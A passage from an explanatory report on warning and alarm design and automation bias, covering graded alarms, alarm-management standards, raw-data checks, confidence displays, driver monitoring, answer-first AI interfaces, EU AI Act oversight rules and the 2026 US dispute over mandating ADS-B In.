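| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. If they chose at random among alerts that looked alike, the table implies about 34, 22 and 18 wrong decisions respectively. The lowest possible number was about 17 with either graded alarm, because a needless repair was penalized as heavily as a missed fault and acting on red alone was enough to reach it. So the fourth stage gave them no information they needed. It seems to have helped because they stopped taking chances on the least reliable alerts.

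The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not fall significantly, and neither graded alarm improved the students' other work. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, a three-stage alarm helped with the other work, but those students had answered 70% of the two-stage alarms, so they had more wasted effort to cut.

Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had treated the four stages as two, acting on red and amber and ignoring yellow. If so, a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold might work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* and found that only the four-stage alarm and the higher-threshold two-stage alarm helped the person and machine together tell faults from normal cases better than a sensitive two-stage alarm did. The higher-threshold alarm led to the fewest missed faults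 overall, although it missed more on its own. People probably answered it more often because more of its alarms were correct.

Results from aviation are mixed. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit for student pilots from a three-level traffic alert over a two-level one, but called for more research on likelihood alerts, which are graded by how probable the hazard is. In Clark and Bustamante's *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (2008), forty students flew a simulated aircraft and decided whether to respond to engine alarms. Accuracy was scored on a scale where 0.5 means responding to false alarms as readily as to true ones. When malfunctions were rare (10%), a graded alarm raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.77. Together with the students' overall tendency to respond, these scores imply that they answered about 70% of true alarms and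 16% of false ones with the graded alarm, compared with about 40% of each when all alarms looked alike. When malfunctions were common (90%), students answered nearly every alarm, and grading made no difference.

The tank alarm illustrates the effect of grading when the hazard is much rarer, since the tank overheats in only 1 shift in 1,000. Suppose a yellow warning comes on at the present threshold and a red one at the strictest threshold considered earlier, which catches 58% of overheatings and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 safe shifts.

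| Signal | Shifts per million | Overheatings among them | Share that are overheatings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1,579 | 580 | 37% |
| Yellow | 49,321 | 370 | 0.75% |
| None | 949,100 | 50 | 1 in 19,000 |

A red alarm would sound about once every seven months and a yellow one about once a week. Operators who behaved like the students, answering every red alarm and almost no yellow ones, would catch 580 of every 1,000 overheatings. An operator who answered 1 in 54 ungraded alarms, matching the share that are true, would catch about 18 of every 1,000. Grading would greatly help an operator who has stopped believing the alarm.

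Splitting the alarm into yellow and red could make a conscientious operator perform worse. An operator who shuts down at every plain alarm catches 950 of 1,000 overheatings. By the rule for weighing stakes, shutting down is correct even for a yellow alarm, because its odds multiplied by M/N come to about 7.6. An operator who took yellow to mean "probably nothing" would miss 370 of those 950. The designer can prevent these misses by attaching an action to each signal, so that yellow means "read the gauge" and red means "shut down". If the gauge is accurate and has its own sensor, yellow alarms would cost an average of 25 cents per shift in walks to the gauge, instead of about $49 in needless shutdowns.

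### Alarm standards for process plants

A graded signal barely helps an operator who has more alarms than they can read. Process industries address this with alarm management standards. The best known are Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), first issued in 1999, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. Their basic rule is that a signal should be an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator. Companies review each alarm, record its cause, consequence and expected response, and remove alarms that need no response.

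The standards also set benchmarks for how many alarms one operator should receive. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in steady operation, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. The 275 alarms in 11 minutes at Milford Haven came at 25 times the flood threshold. At Washington's Metrorail control centre, track-circuit alarms alone came at about eight times the acceptable average, and a small share of the circuits produced most of them. The reviews the standards require start with the sources that produce the most alarms. Repairing those circuits would have removed most of the alarms and some real hazards.

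Even a small burst of alarms can include more than operators use. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes a 1972 study in which seven alarms came up at once. Skilled operators appeared never to use more than four of them, and often used only one.

A company can meet a target for alarm rates without making its alarms more believable. The tank alarm sounds about once a week, far below any limit, but 98 of every 100 alarms are false. Suppressing alarms to meet the target also makes it harder for operators to tell whether silence means that nothing is wrong or that an alarm is off, unless the display shows which alarms are off.

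### Raw data beside the alert

The most direct way to help an operator judge a warning is to put the evidence next to it. Manzey and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 256 people. In the first, participants could not check the alarms, and 16 of the 35 whose alarms were correct half the time or less ignored at least 90% of them. In the second, participants could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. None of the 32 whose alarms were correct only 10% or 30% of the time ignored that many. They checked most alarms and made the right decision on 98% and 95% of them, respectively.

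People with better alarms did worse. When 70% of alarms were correct, participants often acted without checking, and only 82% of their decisions about alarms were right. They seem to have accepted the risk of a needless repair much more readily than an equal risk of a missed fault, although both errors lost them the same number of points.

Each check took about eight seconds, during which participants could not do their other task. Those with the least reliable alarms placed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to 14 seconds made little difference to how often people checked alarms, but adding a third task did, and three of the 12 people whose alarms were correct 10% of the time went back to ignoring more than nine in ten of them. Raw data are therefore least likely to be useful during an emergency, when the operator has the most to do.

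The image was also always right and easy to read. In the life-support simulation, the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened readings that contradicted it but had not taken them in, so people may not use the data a display shows. A display can reduce that risk by showing the comparison directly, for example by drawing the tank alarm's reading and the gauge's reading on the same scale.

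Operators sometimes have no raw data to check a warning against, or too little time to check it. Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators binding instructions to respond to every alarm, rather than letting them decide case by case, when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Airline crews already work this way with manoeuvre commands from their collision-avoidance system.

### Confidence, status and commands

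An operator who knows only that an aid is right 90% of the time has to treat all its advice alike. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave some pilots a confidence level that changed with the situation. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while the other half also had a continually updated display of its confidence, including the recent trend.

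Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals are particularly useful because a pilot who treats a tailplane stall as a wing stall has to correct the mistake quickly. But each group had only 15 pilots, all instructors, who may interpret a confidence level better than ordinary pilots.

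The stall rates from the earlier icing experiment (30% without an aid, 18% with correct advice and 89% with wrong advice) can be used to estimate how much such a display could help. Suppose an aid is right 99% of the time in four-fifths of cases and 54% of the time in the rest, or 90% overall. A pilot who always followed it would stall in about 25% of encounters. A pilot who followed it only when its confidence was high, and otherwise flew as if there were no aid, would stall in about 21%. This gain depends on the confidence levels being accurate. If the aid displayed 99% confidence in the cases where it was right 54% of the time, it would encourage pilots to follow its least reliable advice.

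Feedback can also help people judge an aid, but not always. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, telling students after each decision whether they had been right made them rely more on an aid that was better than they were, and improved their results. It did not make them rely less on an aid that was worse. The researchers suggest that people think of the aid as a teammate whose contribution should count for something. Such feedback is rarely available at work. For example, an operator who shuts down a tank may never learn whether it would have overheated.

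Designers can also choose whether a display reports a condition or recommends an action. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong information did the most harm when the display gave a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who sees "ice on tailplane" still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the feel of the controls doesn't match tailplane icing.

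That extra step takes time, which is why collision-avoidance systems give commands. The systems also coordinate the two aircraft so that one climbs while the other descends, and a crew that follows its own judgement instead can undo this. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while its system was commanding it to climb. The other aircraft was descending as its own system directed, and 71 people died in the collision. Commands suit hazards where the sensor is very good, the response is standard and seconds matter. Diagnosing ice or a disease seldom meets all three conditions.

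Each signal should have one meaning. After the Helios accident, in which the crew apparently mistook a cabin-pressure horn for a takeoff warning, the FAA required many 737s to have separate labelled lights for the two conditions. The horn stayed the same, so pilots still have to look for the light. Pilots could not remember a separate sound for each of hundreds of conditions. Spoken messages and written labels don't need memorising, but speech is slower than a tone and can clash with radio calls.

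### Showing when silence means little

None of these designs helps when the alarm doesn't sound, but a display can still show whether the silence is evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose the tank's control panel had a sketch of the tank, with shading only on the part the sensor measures and none at the top. An operator who heard the pump running rough would see that the sensor could not detect a hot layer at the top. With the costs used earlier, knowing this changes the right decision from carrying on to shutting down.

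Coverage can also change from minute to minute. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver kept displaying a precise position after it lost its satellites, and only small letters marked the change. A chart could instead have surrounded the estimated position with a circle that grew with time since the last satellite fix. The ship drifted 17 nautical miles in about 33 hours, so a circle whose radius grew by a little over half a nautical mile an hour would have included its true position. Similarly, LaGuardia's surveillance display could have marked the two merged targets as uncertain instead of showing them like any others.

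A computer can check for stuck sensors. The gauge at Buncefield froze at 03:05 while petrol was flowing in at about 550 cubic metres an hour. In 15 minutes the level should have risen by more than 2% of the tank's capacity. A rule that flagged any reading that stayed the same for 15 minutes during filling would have alerted the supervisors at about 03:20, more than two hours before the tank overflowed. The computer would have needed data showing that this tank was filling, which the supervisors themselves seem to have been confused about. The rule would also have raised false alerts whenever road tankers drew fuel out as fast as it arrived.

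These examples are reconstructions of accidents, and hindsight makes it easy to choose the right display. McGuirl and Sarter's experiment is closer to a real test, because pilots did use information about when their aid's confidence was low. But they were dealing with ice, which gave them a reason to look at the display. An operator without such a reason may overlook a growing circle as easily as a slowly moving needle. Operators may also misread a light that shows the sensor is working as a sign that the tank is safe.

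### A second detector

A more demanding remedy is to add an independent detector. If the tank had a second alarm as accurate as the first, with its own sensor and independent errors, the two together would give the following results.

| Alarms sounding | Shifts per million | Overheatings among them | Risk of overheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,400 | About 902 | 27% |
| One | 95,000 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
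| Neither | 901,600 | 2.5 | 1 in 361,000 |

Silence from both alarms would be about 19 times as reassuring as silence from a single alarm. When only one sounds, the two signals cancel out, and the operator knows no more than before the shift began. The alarms would disagree about twice a week, so operators would need a quick way to check which is right, such as an independent gauge.

Separate sensors do not guarantee independence. At Buncefield, the high-level switch did not rely on the gauge that stuck, but a missing padlock had disabled it. A second detector needs regular tests and a display of its own condition, because it gives false reassurance if it fails silently.

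### Monitoring the driver

When a system relies mainly on the driver to watch the road, its designer can have it monitor the driver. Most systems do this by sensing force on the steering wheel or by tracking the driver's head and eyes with a camera. In the two BlueCruise crashes, the cars' monitoring did not detect the drivers' glances away from the road.

Drivers also adapt to attention monitors by learning to satisfy them, which is easier than watching the road continuously. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by car insurers, followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. As the drivers learned how the warnings worked, they responded to them sooner, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of a warning.

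The study included only 14 drivers, too few to give a reliable rate. A camera may be harder to satisfy than a steering-wheel sensor, but it cannot detect whether a driver who looks at the road is thinking about it, as the pilots whose minds wandered in the simulator show. Stricter monitoring can also lead people to switch the system off, which would help in some conditions and hurt in others. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers.

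### Judgement before advice

AI aids often show their answer along with the case, before the clinician has formed an independent view. Some interfaces withhold the answer until the user has recorded a judgement. In a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so they may do little for the people who most need them.

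In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI aid, which appeared either at the start or after they had given a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not take significantly longer, though the experiment differed from working through a full hospital list.

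Disagreeing with an AI regardless of its accuracy is not good judgement. If an aid is right nine times in ten, a design that makes readers reject more of its advice indiscriminately loses nine good recommendations for every bad one it avoids. People may also interpret later evidence in favour of an answer they have already recorded, as participants did with their preferred brands, so committing early can lead them to keep a wrong diagnosis as well as a right one.

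Wrong advice can still mislead people who answer before seeing it. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians answered every question alone first, yet some still gave up right answers for the assistant's wrong ones. The main practical benefit of answering first may be that a hospital can store both answers and measure how often its clinicians change their minds, and whether the changes help. It cannot do this if the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

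### What the rules require

In the United States, section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations sorts flight-deck alerts on large aircraft into three groups by urgency. Warnings require immediate awareness and an immediate response, cautions require immediate awareness and a later response, and advisories require awareness and possibly a later response. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The rule has applied in its present form since January 2011, and European certification rules have a matching provision.

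Several of the rule's requirements address failures described earlier. An alert must give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do, which one horn with two meanings does poorly. It must remain intelligible when several alerts come at once. Designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, and if someone suppresses a faulty alert, the cockpit must show unmistakably that it is off. The rule does not require any indication of how likely an alert is to be true. Amber indicates urgency in the cockpit but probability on a likelihood alarm, so using both on one panel could confuse the crew.

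The rule applies to new designs, but older ones can remain in production for decades. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the remaining versions of Boeing's 737 MAX to be certified without a fully compliant alerting system. As a condition, it required the aircraft to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings.

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two people must normally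 confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some aids that clinicians use today may never have to comply.

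The article covers fewer of the settings in which people over-rely on automation than its wording suggests. The Act leaves cars, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways largely to their own sector rules and does not apply to military systems. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendment also took AI in industrial machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Awareness alone is also a weak requirement, since Skitka's students still followed 43% of wrong prompts after learning about automation bias. A provider could satisfy the awareness clause with a paragraph in a manual. The clauses on interpreting and reversing output give more support to displays of confidence and raw data.

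### The dispute over receiving position signals

US accident investigators and the aviation regulator have disagreed during 2026 over whether to require a new source of warnings. Aircraft in busy US airspace must already broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's signals and can show pilots where those aircraft are. After the Washington collision, the NTSB recommended requiring ADS-B In, with a traffic display and audible alerts, wherever ADS-B Out is mandatory.

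On 14 September the NTSB said 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations from the accident were "unacceptable", including the one on ADS-B In (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*, AVweb). The FAA had not said whether it would pursue a rule, and the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, asked how many more decades the board would have to repeat the recommendation. The FAA had concentrated on other measures, including reviews of helicopter routes around major cities and a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. Those measures address the cause the NTSB listed first, the route's closeness to the approach path.

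The case for the equipment rests on simulations of the flight. An ADS-B alert could have reached the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The advisory they received came at 19 seconds. The extra 40 seconds would have been ample for a crew to find the helicopter or abandon the approach. The simulations cannot show whether the crew would have done either while lining up with a runway and hearing a controller's calls suggesting that the helicopter had them in sight.

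A receiver can also miss aircraft that do not broadcast their positions. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the helicopter was flying without ADS-B Out that night because of security concerns. US ground stations relay radar positions for some aircraft that do not broadcast, but pilots who saw an empty display still could not assume that the sky was empty. The rules for military aircraft therefore affect how much other crews can infer from an empty display.

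On 17 November, House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out. They had not yet settled the provisions for military aircraft, according to Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. The bill the Senate passed earlier set a deadline of the end of 2031 and allowed many light private aircraft to use cheaper equipment such as portable receivers. The pilots' union wants traffic alerting built into the cockpit, according to Ryan (2026), in *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*. A portable receiver could satisfy the law but share the weakness of the Army's tablets, which helicopter crews seldom watched and could not hear.

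The agreement was not yet law in early December. The Army had put off resuming helicopter training flights near the airport, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, after lawmakers and the NTSB objected that the safety measures were not in place.
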